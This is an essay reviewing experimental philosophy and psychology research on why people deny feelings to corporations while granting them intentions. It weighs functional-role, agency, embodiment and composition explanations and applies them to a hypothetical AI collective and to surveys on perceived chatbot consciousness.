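If Acme prompts no impulse, as the account says, that explains why people don't feel drawn to say that Acme is in pain, but not why they reject the idea so firmly. People rated Acme's pain close to the bottom of the scale. If they merely had no inclination to say yes, they might as easily have been unsure and answered near the middle.

A defender of the model could say that people deny feelings by default to anything that doesn't seem like an agent, so they need no special reason to deny that a stone is in pain. This reply works for stones, but people don't treat Acme like a stone, since they readily say that it intends to release a new product.

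A more serious difficulty is explaining why people attribute intentions to Acme but not feelings. According to Adleberg, classing a thing as an agent inclines people to attribute desires, intentions and feelings to it. If Acme doesn't trigger that classification, people should have no impulse to attribute intentions to it either. Since they do attribute intentions to it, they must do so some other way, presumably by thinking about what the company does. The necessity thesis concerns only quick and automatic inclinations, so it allows people to attribute feelings by the same kind of reasoning. The enchanted chair and the ghost suggest that they sometimes can, since people granted both of them feelings even though neither had eyes or any ordinary way of moving. Something must therefore stop people from inferring that Acme feels pain as they infer that it has plans, and the AGENCY model doesn't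 include anything that would.

A defender of the AGENCY model could use the functional-role explanation to account for the gap between thoughts and feelings, which the model doesn't explain on its own. The AGENCY model would add that people have no contrary impulse to overcome when they deny feelings to Acme, which might be why they are so much surer about Acme than about ants. The model would then supplement the functional-role explanation rather than compete with it.

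### Two processes

Arico and his colleagues treat the model as half of a larger theory, which Sytsma describes as having two processes. The "low road" is fast, automatic and specialised for detecting agents, while the "high road" is slow and deliberate, and people use it to think about any subject. A person's considered answer about a mind can come from either process, or from the high road correcting the low road.

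Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, use this theory to help explain why physical accounts of consciousness seem to leave something out. A woman may accept, through the high road, that her pain is activity in her brain. But a neuroscientist's description of firing neurons mentions no eyes or purposeful motion, so it doesn't trigger her low road, and she has no intuition to match her belief. She feels that the description leaves out the pain itself.

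Fiala and colleagues write about the brain, but one can extend this idea to groups. Suppose a philosopher persuades someone that the United States has everything consciousness requires. Her low road would still not respond, and the conclusion would seem absurd even if she could find no fault in the argument. But the comparison also shows that the low road's failure to respond explains little. People who feel that something is missing from the neuroscientist's story are usually puzzled by it, and many of them still accept that brains produce pain. They reject the idea that Acme feels pain without being puzzled by it. Part of the difference must be that they have heard good reasons to connect pain with brains and none to connect it with companies, but those reasons work through the high road.

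In *You, Robot* (2014), Fiala, Nichols and Arico applied the two processes to robots. Jimmy, a simple robot that moves coloured boxes, interacts with its surroundings and moves in a distinctive way, so the low road should incline people to say that it feels pain. When people have time to think, they say that it doesn't. Fiala and his co-authors explain this by the common idea in our culture that robots have no minds, which people apply on the high road. Sytsma objects that this idea covers only pain and emotion, so it gives people no reason to deny that Jimmy sees.

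He and Machery also tested whether reflection changes people's answers about seeing. People who scored higher on a short test of how readily they question their first answer were no more or less likely to say that Jimmy saw blue. To encourage careful thought, the researchers also printed the story so badly that participants had to read it slowly, and most still said that Jimmy saw blue. Reflection evidently doesn't lead people to deny robots every mental state. In another study, Sytsma and Machery added one more of the model's cues by giving Jimmy a face with changing expressions on a screen, and people still denied that Jimmy felt pain.

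None of this refutes the model, because a defender can say that people felt the inclination and overruled it. But this reply makes unhurried answers, including all the ratings of Acme, nearly useless as a test. The defender could attribute any "yes" to the inclination and any "no" to something that blocked it.

### Beeping back

One of the model's three cues is interactive behaviour. Psychologists had some reason to think this cue was enough on its own, because Susan Johnson and her colleagues had found that one-year-olds treat even a faceless object as an agent if it responds to them. Beier and Carey (2013), in *Contingency Is Not Enough*, tested whether the cue is also enough when people only watch the object respond to someone else.

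Infants of 12 to 13 months watched a furry brown box that beeped and flashed a light. In one condition, an experimenter chatted to it and smiled, and it beeped back after each remark. In another, he clapped two sticks with a blank expression, and it beeped back with the same timing. The box then turned to one side. Infants who had seen the conversation tended to look the way it had turned, as they would follow a person's gaze, but infants who had seen the stick clapping did not. Infants still did not follow the turn if the experimenter had stared at the box while clapping the sticks. When he had clapped his hands at it playfully and smiled, they followed its turn, though the result was less clear under some ways of scoring their looks.

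Beier and Carey ran a similar experiment with 89 adults, using a bright green object with no fur or face. Afterwards, the adults wrote down why the object had turned and what had happened. The table shows how many used mental terms, such as "looking" or "wanting".

| What the adults had watched | Used mental terms |
|---|---|
| Experimenter talks, object beeps back | 11 of 19 |
| Experimenter talks, object stays silent | 6 of 20 |
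| Object beeps, experimenter stays silent | 3 of 16 |
| Experimenter claps sticks, object beeps back | 2 of 17 |
| Another strange object flashes, object beeps back | 2 of 17 |

The adults tended to see an agent only when the exchange looked like a conversation; neither friendly talk nor a prompt response was enough. Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a toy robot in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*. The robot's actions gave observers an implicit sense of agency when they saw it as a social actor rather than an object.

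A defender might suggest that the adults in the stick-clapping condition had the impulse but overruled it because they knew people don't communicate with sticks. Beier and Carey use the two strange objects to answer this. The adults had no idea how such objects normally interact, so they had no reason to overrule an impression that one was responding to the other. However, the adults wrote their answers without time pressure, so the experiment can't exclude a brief impulse that didn't affect what they wrote. It also measured only whether people saw a thing as having goals and attention, and didn't test whether they attributed pain or joy to it.

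These results make the model's account of companies more plausible. Much of what a company does in response to others resembles the stick clapping more than the conversation. If a rival cuts its prices and Acme cuts its own, Acme's response is prompt and fits the occasion, but people wouldn't see it as a conversation. A company holds conversations through an employee or a chatbot, and the customer may see the employee or chatbot as the agent instead of the company.

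### Seeing how it works

A thing can also lose its appearance of agency when someone explains its workings. Adleberg argues that people see an agent when they can't explain a thing's behaviour any other way. Once they are told what each part does, they no longer need to see an agent, and they have no inclination to call the thing conscious. She thinks philosophers have been giving readers descriptions with this effect for centuries. Her examples include the philosopher Ned Block's story in which the citizens of China coordinate to carry out the functions of a mind. Most readers feel that this system would not be conscious. Block counted this against functionalism, but Adleberg thinks readers would react the same way to any system he described by its parts, whether or not it was conscious, just as a human being can seem mindless when described as cells moving chemicals around.

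Adleberg's evidence is indirect. Eddy Nahmias and two colleagues found that people attributed less free will and moral responsibility to characters when a story explained their behaviour in terms of neuroscience instead of thoughts and plans. Anthony Jack and colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought either about other people's mental states or about mechanical puzzles, such as where a flare fired from a moving snowmobile would land. Each task increased activity in one network of brain regions and reduced it in the network used for the other task. This suggests that it is hard to think about something in both ways at once, but neither team asked participants whether anything was conscious. Adleberg proposed a direct test, in which everyone would read the same description of a system but see pictures either of its inner workings or of its behaviour from outside.

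Her argument applies well to Block's nation, which he describes citizen by citizen, but less well to Acme, because "Acme Corporation is feeling excruciating pain" doesn't mention any parts. Readers could supply the mechanism themselves, since everyone knows roughly how a company works. Adleberg says something like this about robots. She would expect a barista who had never heard of robots to think that R2-D2 from *Star Wars* was conscious, whereas most of us know that robots are machines and correct that impression. But if this kind of knowledge prevents people from seeing companies as agents in the minimal sense, it evidently doesn't prevent them from talking about what companies want and intend.

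The stockbroker's speech also fits poorly with Adleberg's view. It describes Acme department by department, yet people rated the company's depression higher than in the original list. The result doesn't refute her, because departments that reconsider their mistakes aren't much like mechanical parts, but it gives no sign that describing a company's parts makes its feelings harder to accept.

### The humanoid that could only do one thing

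Björnsson and Shepherd came closer to a direct test. Their participants read about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. Some were told that its inner mechanisms were deterministic, so it would always behave the same way given exactly the same inputs. Others were told that it could behave differently each time, even with the same inputs. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether it probably had a conscious mental life in which it sees colours, feels emotions such as joy or fear, and makes decisions.

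The deterministic humanoid had a mean of 2.5 and the other had 4.2. Björnsson and Shepherd removed the mention of decisions in another study, in case people were reacting to it, and the means were 2.7 and 4.0. In a third study, which also asked about free will, choice and moral responsibility, the means were closer, at 3.1 and 3.7, and the difference was only just significant (p = .039). The effect appeared in all three studies, but its size is uncertain.

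All the humanoids behaved almost like people, so they gave the same cues. The difference in ratings must come from what participants believed about the mechanism. This fits Adleberg's idea, because she counts a system as a mechanism when its parts causally determine its behaviour. But Björnsson and Shepherd also told some participants that scientists could predict and control the humanoid, and others that they couldn't. This made no significant difference to the ratings of consciousness in either study that tried it. And participants may have taken "exactly the same way each time" to mean that the humanoid was rigid and simple, in which case the functional-role explanation could account for the result.

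Björnsson and Shepherd present their findings as supporting the AGENCY model and extending it from quick impulses to considered judgments. Their statistical analysis tentatively suggests that determinism lowered ratings of consciousness by changing beliefs about free will, deliberate choice, moral knowledge or responsibility. These are features of agency in a demanding sense, and wasps lack all of them.

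In the popular view, however, companies have several features of agency. People say that companies make decisions, and they blame boards for harmful ones. If people tied consciousness to that kind of agency in general, they should find it easier to say that Acme feels joy than that a wasp does. Extending the model this way may be right for humanoids, but for companies it predicts the opposite of what people say.

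## Being made of other minds: the composition explanation

Unlike the wasp, the humanoid, the enchanted chair and the ghost, a company is made of people, who have feelings of their own. According to the composition explanation, this is why people deny feelings to the company. Knobe and Prinz based this explanation on the enchanted chair. Sytsma and Machery report that the pair reasoned that if people grant feelings to something so unlike a human being, resemblance to humans can't be their criterion. That left a narrower explanation, that people deny feelings to things made of other agents.

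The rule would explain why people are unsure whether robots have feelings but nearly certain that companies don't, since a robot isn't made of other agents. But being made of agents might matter for more than one reason.

### Three claims about parts

The agents claim is that people think nothing made of agents can feel, whatever those agents are like.

People may deny feelings to a company because they think all the feelings in it belong to its staff, with none left over for the company itself. This leftover claim and the agents claim lead to different predictions when the members can think but not feel. Suppose everyone at Acme takes a drug that removes their feelings but leaves their judgment intact. Acme is still made of agents, but if the leftover claim is right, people should now be more willing to say that Acme itself feels worried about its debts.

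According to the simplicity claim, people think only something simple and undivided can feel. Whether the parts have minds would then make no difference, because neither ten thousand switches nor ten thousand clerks are a single undivided thing.

The table shows which things each claim leaves people free to credit with feelings.

| | Agents claim | Leftover claim | Simplicity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
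| Human brain, made of neurons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company with ordinary staff | No | No | No |
| Company whose staff think but feel nothing | No | Yes | No |
| Group of mindless parts, such as switches | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" means only that the claim gives people no reason to deny feelings to a group of switches. They might still deny them for one of the other reasons.

The brain looks like a serious problem for the simplicity claim, because it has billions of parts and nearly everyone thinks people with brains feel pain. The other two claims don't have this problem as long as people assume neurons have no minds.

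### A swarm of bees and a nation with radios

Philosophers discussed cases like these decades before anyone ran a survey about Acme. Barnett (2008) retells two of the best known in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*.

In 1967 Hilary Putnam imagined a swarm of bees with the same functional states as a human being. In Barnett's elaboration, a giant human figure comes over the horizon, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be a swarm of bees. When deciding whether to fire missiles at it, we might add up the suffering of the individual bees, but it would seem absurd to add something for the suffering of the swarm. Putnam concluded that conscious beings can't be made of other conscious beings. His rule applies only to things with conscious parts, so it has the same implications as the leftover claim, and it would no longer exclude the swarm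 if bees turned out to feel nothing.

In Block's 1978 "nation of China" thought experiment, a man's head contains radios instead of a brain. The radios send signals from his senses to the citizens of China and carry signals back to his muscles. A satellite system displays a symbol that everyone in the country can see, and each citizen has simple instructions: if this symbol is showing and those signals arrive, send this signal. Together, the billion or so citizens go through the same functional states as an ordinary brain, so Block could use readers' disbelief that the nation is conscious as an argument against functionalism.

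Both cases fit all three claims. Bees and citizens are agents, we normally assume they have feelings, and a swarm or a nation obviously has parts. To find out which feature causes the reaction, researchers have to vary each one separately.

### Descartes and Hobbes in one skull

Barnett argues that the reactions to the swarm, the nation and several other famous cases all come from our naive conception of a conscious being, which requires it to be simple. He doesn't argue that conscious beings really are simple. If there is good evidence that they aren't, he thinks we should stop relying on these intuitions.

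He starts with just two people. There was presumably something it was like to be Descartes writing the *Meditations*, and something it was like to be Hobbes fleeing the English Civil War. But it seems absurd that there was also something it was like to be the pair. Barnett considers four explanations that compete with simplicity:

1. A pair has too few parts. But adding more people doesn't help. It is just as hard to imagine everyone on earth in excruciating pain while the collection of them is in bliss.
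2. The parts have minds. But a pair of carrots doesn't seem able to feel pain either, and a pair of neurons doesn't seem able to feel sick.
3. The parts don't interact in the right way. So Barnett shrinks Descartes and Hobbes, trains each to do the work of one half of the mathematician Fermat's brain, and puts them in Fermat's skull. When someone pinches Fermat's arm, he looks irritated and says "Stop that!" The pair inside still doesn't seem able to feel.
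4. A pair is a mere collection, which exists wherever its members are, and not a structure. But if Descartes and Hobbes arranged themselves as a throne for Queen Christina, that would be a structure, and it wouldn't seem able to feel either.

Removing one obstacle might have no effect because the others remain, so Barnett also removes them together. He moves from two people to billions, organises them like a brain, and then replaces them with real neurons that sit miles apart and communicate by radio. Last, he leaves an ordinary living body unchanged and asks us to look at it through magic goggles. Through the strongest pair, we see subatomic particles with huge gaps between them, like stars on a clear night. To Barnett, a conscious system of particles seems as absurd as a conscious galaxy. He concludes that whether a thing seems capable of consciousness depends on whether we are thinking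 of it as made of parts.

The neurons are his best evidence against the agents claim. If a pair of neurons seems no more able to feel sick than a pair of people, then a rule about parts with minds can't explain both reactions. But it could still explain one of them. People may deny the feeling to the pair of neurons because two neurons can do so little, and to the pair of people because each person already has a mind.

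The goggles hide the man's face and everything he does, as well as his body's solid appearance, so the functional-role explanation and the AGENCY model predict the same reaction. A fairer version would keep his behaviour in view, perhaps by letting us see the particles with one eye and the laughing man with the other. Barnett also reports his own reactions throughout, often saying "to my mind", and other people might find the brain-like systems less absurd than the pair.

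His reply about ordinary people and their brains is that when we say a human body is conscious, we normally mean that a conscious being occupies it, not that the body *is* the conscious being. We can imagine waking up in Paul McCartney's body, but we can't make sense of a desk swapping bodies with a chair, because we think a desk just is its body. When we do treat a body as the thing that feels, we usually see it as one solid object and ignore its parts.

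This reply would also cover the enchanted chair, since readers may imagine that the sorceress has put a mind inside it. But the reply makes the simplicity claim hard to refute, because whenever people credit something with feelings, Barnett can say that they imagined an occupant or overlooked its parts. To test the claim, researchers would have to check separately how people were thinking of the thing.

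### Why pains and not plans?

A company is made of people whether it is planning a new product or supposedly suffering, so each of the three claims needs a reason to treat feelings differently from plans.

A defender of the agents claim could answer that members can form a plan together, but can't combine their feelings into a pain that the group has. One department at Acme books a factory, another hires sales staff, and the result is a plan to launch in January, even if no employee knows all of it. Feelings don't seem to combine this way. If a thousand employees each have a mild headache, nobody has a severe one. This explanation of the difference is plausible, but it is a guess about how people think.

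Jenkins et al. found that people can reason about what a group believes and wants over and above what its members believe and want. Members' beliefs evidently don't stop people from attributing beliefs to the group, so the leftover claim also has to explain why members' feelings would stop people from attributing feelings to it.

Barnett's version of the simplicity claim is too broad, because he extends it to understanding. In John Searle's Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that the person and the rules together don't understand Chinese. Barnett explains our agreement by saying that only something with experiences can understand, and that a person plus some rules isn't simple enough to have any. If people reasoned this way about companies, they should also find it unnatural to say that Acme knows things. But participants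 found it fairly natural to say that Acme "knows that it can never compete with GenCorp". People may use "know" more loosely than "understand", but to explain the ratings of Acme, the simplicity claim has to apply to feelings alone.

Another possibility, which Arico mentions in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, is that people have a separate mental category for group agents that disposes them to attribute some states to groups but not feelings. He thinks this adds an unnecessary category. It would also leave open why the category excludes feelings.

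### Does the nation behave like one creature?

Sytsma and Machery explain more simply why composition seems to matter. They suggest that people don't readily imagine that a corporation, "as a conglomeration of other agents", could have a state that does what joy does. On this view, being made of people makes Acme seem less capable of joy only because it suggests that Acme doesn't behave like a single creature, since its employees go home at night and disagree with one another.

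Block's nation looks like a good answer to this, because he stipulates that it has the same functional states as a brain. It also controls a human body, with a face that can smile and cry. If people accept that and still deny that the nation feels anything, they can't be relying on a difference in function.

But they may not accept it. Someone who reads about a billion people with radios may picture a slow and chaotic crowd, even though Block says otherwise. Experimenters would need to ask readers what the man would do if he stubbed his toe, and whether he would remember it the next day.

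In Block's case, the nation does what a brain does, but the man is the one who winces. Barnett can easily suppose that someone would stay conscious while tiny people gradually replaced his neurons, and finds it absurd only that the structure of tiny people could itself be conscious. A defender of the functional-role explanation can accept both reactions by saying that people attribute pain to whatever behaves as if it were in pain. People may deny that the nation is in pain for the same reason they wouldn't normally say that Jane's neurons are in pain when she stubs her toe. So Block's case answers the functional reply only if people deny pain to the whole creature, including the body that winces.

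Another of Block's cases comes closer to isolating composition. He imagines that tiny spaceships with alien pilots gradually replace all the subatomic particles in a person's body and do exactly what the particles did. The person looks and acts the same, and no method in psychology or neurophysiology would reveal a difference, but the person is now made of agents and their ships. Block thinks this person would still be conscious. If ordinary people agree with him, the case is a counterexample to the strict claim that people deny feelings to anything made of agents.

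Barnett disagrees with Block, but he asks a different question. Block assumes that we are physical systems with parts, and asks whether such a system would stay conscious after the replacement. Barnett sets that assumption aside and asks whether a swarm of spaceships, considered as a swarm, could have an experience in addition to those of its pilots. People could easily say yes to Block and no to Barnett. A survey should therefore ask some participants about the person and others about the swarm.

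### Students in Hong Kong

Block's argument assumes that people generally find it absurd that a nation could be conscious. Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian questioned this in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010), which compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. According to Arico, the Hong Kong participants were students taking courses in English at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they answered in English. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in the factor being tested.

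People in Hong Kong also rated feelings as less natural for groups, but with a smaller gap between groups and individuals. Huebner and his colleagues connect this with earlier work by Yoshihisa Kashima and others on what makes people see a group as a single thing. People in all the cultures studied saw individuals as much more of a unit than groups when asked about a fixed underlying essence, but only Western participants did when asked about the ability to act. Huebner and his colleagues suggest that the intuition against conscious groups may partly reflect Western individualism, so philosophers shouldn't put much weight on it.

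This result is hard for Barnett to explain. If the idea of a conscious being required simplicity, people in Hong Kong should reject conscious groups as firmly as Americans do, unless they have a different idea of a conscious being. But the study doesn't show what the Hong Kong participants were responding to. Kashima's findings suggest that people in East Asia more readily see a group as something that acts, so they may find it easier to imagine a group with states that work like feelings. In that case, the functional-role explanation would account for the smaller gap.

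The sentences also allowed a distributive reading. "Destiny's Child is feeling insecure after its poor performance last night" could mean only that the three singers feel insecure, though the word "its" makes this reading less likely. The participants in Hong Kong were students who worked in English, so they may have had more contact with Western ways of thinking than most people there. If so, the study probably understates the cultural difference.

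### The group's mind and the members' minds

*The paradox of group mind* lists the qualities of a group's members and the group's lack of a body as possible reasons why "Acme is experiencing great joy" sounds strange. The evidence about members comes from psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young, who reported in 2012 that the more mind people see in a group, the less they see in its members. This seems to be what the leftover claim predicts.

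In their first study, 24 people rated 20 groups, including McDonald's, the New York Yankees and all Facebook users. They judged how much each group had a mind of its own, how much its average member did, and how cohesive the group was. Groups that scored higher for mind tended to have members who scored lower, with a correlation of −.60 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). More cohesive groups tended to score higher for mind (.87), and their members tended to score lower (−.78). A second study, with 18 people and 20 other groups, gave similar results.

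Cohesive groups might differ from other groups in many ways, so Waytz and Young then varied cohesion directly. They described twelve student clubs to 62 people. For example, some read that everyone in the drama club was a final-year student from Ypsilanti, Michigan, and lived in the same house. Others read that the members came from around the world and lived all over the city. In a fourth study, 25 people watched cartoon fish that moved either together or separately. The table gives the mean ratings of mind, from 1 to 7.

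| | The group | Its average member |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit clubs | 4.48 | 5.43 |
| Clubs in between | 3.59 | 5.89 |
| Loose-knit clubs | 3.15 | 6.05 |
| Fish that move together | 4.72 | 2.52 |
| Fish that move separately | 3.36 | 5.16 |

These results don't support the leftover claim as strongly as they seem to. Participants still attributed plenty of mind to the members of close-knit clubs, more than to the clubs themselves, so the clubs evidently didn't use it all up. People also don't seem to divide a fixed amount of mind between a group and its members, because the gains and losses didn't match. Close-knit clubs scored 1.33 points higher than loose-knit ones, but their members scored only 0.62 lower. For the fish that moved together, the group gained 1.36 points and the members lost 2.64.

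Waytz and Young offer three explanations of their own. People may have only a limited amount of mind to attribute, or they may stop looking for minds once they have found one that explains what the group did. Either explanation would resemble the leftover claim. The third is that cohesion may instead have two separate effects, making the group look single-minded and its members look less independent. The studies don't show which explanation is right.

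They also weren't about feelings. In the first study, Waytz and Young described having a mind as being able to make plans, have intentions and think for oneself. People attribute those states to companies anyway. If thinking of employees' minds kept people from attributing any mental state to the company, it should sound strange to say that a company has plans, not just that it feels pain.

### Changing only what is inside the parts

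Neither the Hong Kong study nor the trade-off studies separate composition from function or from the lack of a body. All the groups had members with minds, and none had a single body. The fish that moved together behaved more like one creature, so the functional-role explanation also predicts that people would see more mind in them.

A better experiment would compare groups that do the same things and differ only in what their parts contain. Suppose divers find ten thousand small shells scattered across a mile of seabed. The shells exchange signals and move together. When one area gets hot, they all withdraw, shelter the damaged shells and avoid that area afterwards. Some participants read that each shell contains a creature with thoughts and feelings, which responds to its neighbours' signals without knowing what the whole group is doing. Others read that the creatures think but feel nothing,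 or that each shell contains only a mindless switch. Everyone then rates whether the group as a whole is in pain, and whether it is trying to get away from the heat.

If the agents claim is right, people should be more willing to attribute pain to the group with switches than to either group with creatures. If the leftover claim is right, ratings should be low only when the creatures have feelings. All three groups should score low for pain if the simplicity claim is right, but also if people require a single body. To distinguish these two explanations, a fourth version could put the switches inside one large shell while still describing them one by one. The group would then have a single body without being simple, so it should score higher than the scattered switches if people require a single body.

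The functional-role explanation predicts equal ratings for all four versions only if participants believe that they work equally well. Some may suspect that the creatures, unlike switches, would get tired or disobey. Participants should therefore also predict what the shells would do if the heat came back. If they expected the same behaviour from creatures and switches but attributed less pain to the group made of creatures, that would be good evidence that having members with minds itself makes people less willing to attribute pain to a group.

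## What each explanation predicts for AI collectives

Engineers can already build something like the bed of signalling shells out of computer programs. Programs can divide up work and share information much as a company's employees do, but people are far less likely to think that each program has feelings. A team of programs therefore separates two things that always occur together in a company: coordinated work and members who are thought to have feelings.

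Suppose a city archive hires a service called Lantern to transcribe two million handwritten letters. Lantern consists of 400 copies of a language model (the type of program behind chatbots) running on rented servers. It is an AI collective, meaning many AI systems, or many running copies of one system, that share information and act towards common ends. The copies use a message board to divide up the letters and report problems. The archivists never deal with individual copies. They type questions into one chat window and get answers signed "Lantern".

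A storage fault starts erasing finished transcripts. One copy notices and posts a warning. Within minutes the others stop transcribing and move their finished work somewhere safe, and for the next week they save everything twice and avoid the storage unit that failed. A month later the copies find a method that halves their errors, and they all adopt it. Would people say that Lantern was afraid of losing its work, or that it was pleased with the new method?

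### Four answers about Lantern

The functional-role explanation gives the most favourable answer about fear.

1. People attribute fear to something only if they think it has a state that does what fear does. Fear typically starts with a sign of danger, makes its owner drop other goals and protect what is at risk, and leaves it wary afterwards.
2. The warning had all these effects on Lantern.
3. So people who know what happened that night have no functional reason to deny that Lantern was afraid. If they need nothing beyond the role, they should say that it was.

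If the copies had only written "data loss detected" in a log and carried on transcribing, people should say no. People should also say no if they never find out what the copies did, which is likely for an archivist who sees only the chat window. Lantern has an advantage over Acme because, although it can't tremble, it can write "I'm worried about the letters", which is one of the concrete things frightened people do.

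Pleasure is harder to recognise in this case. Someone who is pleased with a method keeps using it, but so does someone who merely thinks it works. Nothing else about Lantern's behaviour changes, so the functional-role explanation predicts that people will be more willing to call it afraid than pleased.

The embodiment explanation predicts that people will say neither, because Lantern has no flesh and doesn't look like a person. Lantern does run on physical servers, and destroying them all would stop it, but they are more like Acme's offices than a body, because the copies could move to another city overnight and still be Lantern. The servers are also rented and may run other customers' programs. A version of Lantern that could only ever run in one sealed cabinet would have a better claim to a body of its own.

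If a body matters more for some feelings than for others, "pleased" may sound less strange than "afraid". People associate fear with a pounding heart, but pleasure at a good method has no such obvious bodily sign. In Huebner's experiments, a robot body lowered ratings of pain but did not reliably lower ratings of happiness. This is limited support for the prediction, which is the opposite of what the functional-role explanation predicts.

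On the AGENCY model, whether people attribute feelings to Lantern depends on how they encounter it. An engineer reading logs sees no eyes or movement and has no exchange with Lantern, so she should feel no impulse to attribute fear or pleasure to it. An archivist using the chat window gets prompt, relevant replies. Adults in Beier and Carey's study tended to describe even a faceless green object in mental terms when it seemed to hold a conversation, so the archivist should feel some inclination to treat Lantern as an agent with feelings. She may overrule that inclination when she remembers that she is talking to software.

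Her inclination also concerns whoever seems to be talking to her, which is a single character called Lantern. She may not be thinking about 400 copies at all. We can't tell from the model whether she would still have the inclination if someone showed her the message board.

The composition explanation's prediction depends on which of its claims one adopts. If people think nothing made of agents can feel, they should deny that Lantern is afraid, provided they regard the copies as agents. If they think the members' feelings leave none for the group, they have a reason to deny it only if they also think the copies feel. If they think only undivided things can feel, they should deny it whatever the copies are like, unless the single chat window makes them forget that Lantern has parts.

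Someone who holds the leftover claim and thinks programs feel nothing should be less reluctant to attribute fear to Lantern than to a firm of 400 clerks who transcribe the same letters and react to the fault in the same way. They still need a positive reason to say Lantern is afraid, since the leftover claim only removes an obstacle.

| Explanation | Is Lantern afraid? | Is Lantern pleased? | The answer depends on |
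|---|---|---|---|
| Functional role | Yes, if the role is enough | Perhaps | Whether people know how the state changes what Lantern does |
| Embodiment | No | No, perhaps less firmly | Whether servers count as a body |
| AGENCY model, silent logs | No impulse to say so | No impulse to say so | Whether people notice any cue |
| AGENCY model, chat window | An impulse to say yes | An impulse to say yes | Whether reflection overrules it |
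| Composition, agents claim | No | No | Whether the copies count as agents |
| Composition, leftover claim | No obstacle | No obstacle | Whether people think the copies feel |
| Composition, simplicity claim | No | No | Whether people think of Lantern as having parts |

### How much feeling people see in a chatbot

The closest evidence is about single chatbots, which also lack bodies. In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 US residents about ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the respondents thought such tools had some degree of consciousness and could have experiences such as feelings, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024).

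That makes the belief sound stronger than it probably was. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 US adults in July and August 2024. It ran from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). The 57% who chose 2 or more counted as seeing some possibility of consciousness. But the median answer was 6 and the mean 21.5, so many of them were close to saying no.

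The participants also rated ChatGPT on twenty specific mental states, answering questions such as "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?" The ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100. The other ten, including fear, happiness and pleasure, averaged 12. People show much the same gap when they judge Acme, which, unlike ChatGPT, is made of people.

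Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found similar doubts when they asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for probabilities in May 2024. The median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. The medians rose to 30% and 25% for 2034, and to 60% and 70% for 2100. Few respondents can have thought that an AI system without a living body could never have feelings, unless they were imagining future systems with living bodies.

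The survey also asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to do certain jobs as well as a human. Most of the public thought an AI therapist, judge or author of a complex book would need it, but no job on the list got a majority among the researchers. The public's answers fit the functional-role explanation fairly well, since they suggest that much of the public would take some abilities as a sign of experience. They don't show that people think experience consists in those abilities.

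These percentages don't make clear what people mean when they call a chatbot conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically investigated the range of mental states behind such statements. The same person may also see a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another, according to *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026). Finally, the surveys cover chatbots from 2024 or earlier, and people who have since used more capable ones may answer differently.

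### A puppy, a vacuum cleaner and a corporation

Testing whether a body makes the difference requires comparing chatbots with machines that have bodies. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 people in the United States rate AI systems, animals, objects and a corporation. Each person saw 13 of the 26 entities, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. Participants answered "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" and the same question about pleasure, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

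Participants rated ChatGPT about the same as a rock. The highest-rated AI was Jennie, a robot puppy that responds to touch with lifelike movements, facial expressions and sounds. It scored 17, compared with 97 for an adult human.

Jennie's place at the top fits the embodiment explanation, but having a body didn't always help. A four-legged industrial robot called Spot and a self-driving Tesla scored about the same as ChatGPT. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest of the AIs at 4.9, slightly but reliably below two programs that only play board games. The likeness claim fits the scores better, since Jennie looks like a puppy and the humanoid robot Sophia also scored above most of the AIs.

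But Sophia scored about the same as Replika, a companion chatbot with a virtual human body. Participants read that Replika provides emotional support and empathic conversation, so its appearance, its function or both may have raised its score. The same is true of Jennie, whose description also mentioned emotional support. Her face, movements and responses to touch are also the cues the AGENCY model lists.

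The corporation's score is the hardest result for the embodiment and composition explanations to account for. It was slightly higher than the score of Jennie, the highest-scoring AI in the study, even though Jennie, unlike a corporation, has a body and is not made up of people. In the rough comparison between Acme and Huebner's robots, people seemed much surer that companies lack feelings than that robots do. Ladak and colleagues measured both on the same scale and found the opposite order.

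The most likely way to reconcile the two is that participants were thinking of a corporation's staff when they rated its "physical or emotional pain". The description called it "a legal entity that is separate from its owners" but didn't distinguish it from its employees. Huebner's robots also behaved just like humans, which Jennie does not. The result doesn't refute either explanation, but it is a reason to stop assuming that companies are at the bottom of the scale.

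### What a chatbot says

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 99 passages from conversations with one language model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers scored each passage for eight features, including fluency, logical reasoning and the expression of emotion. Then 123 South Koreans, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious each passage made the AI seem, from 1 to 5.

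The eight features together predicted the ratings of 82 participants. The AI seemed more conscious to many of them when it reflected on itself (a significant effect for 39) or expressed emotions of its own (35). It tended to seem less conscious when a passage mainly displayed knowledge, again with a significant effect for 39 people. The participants differed a good deal, with one cluster responding mostly to surprising answers and another mostly to emotion.

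Claude had no body in any of the passages, so having a body can't account for these differences. The functional-role explanation accounts for them better, since feelings typically lead people to talk about them but not to recite facts. But the study shows only that certain features correlated with higher ratings. Emotional passages may have differed in other ways too, and participants may have taken the AI's word about its feelings.

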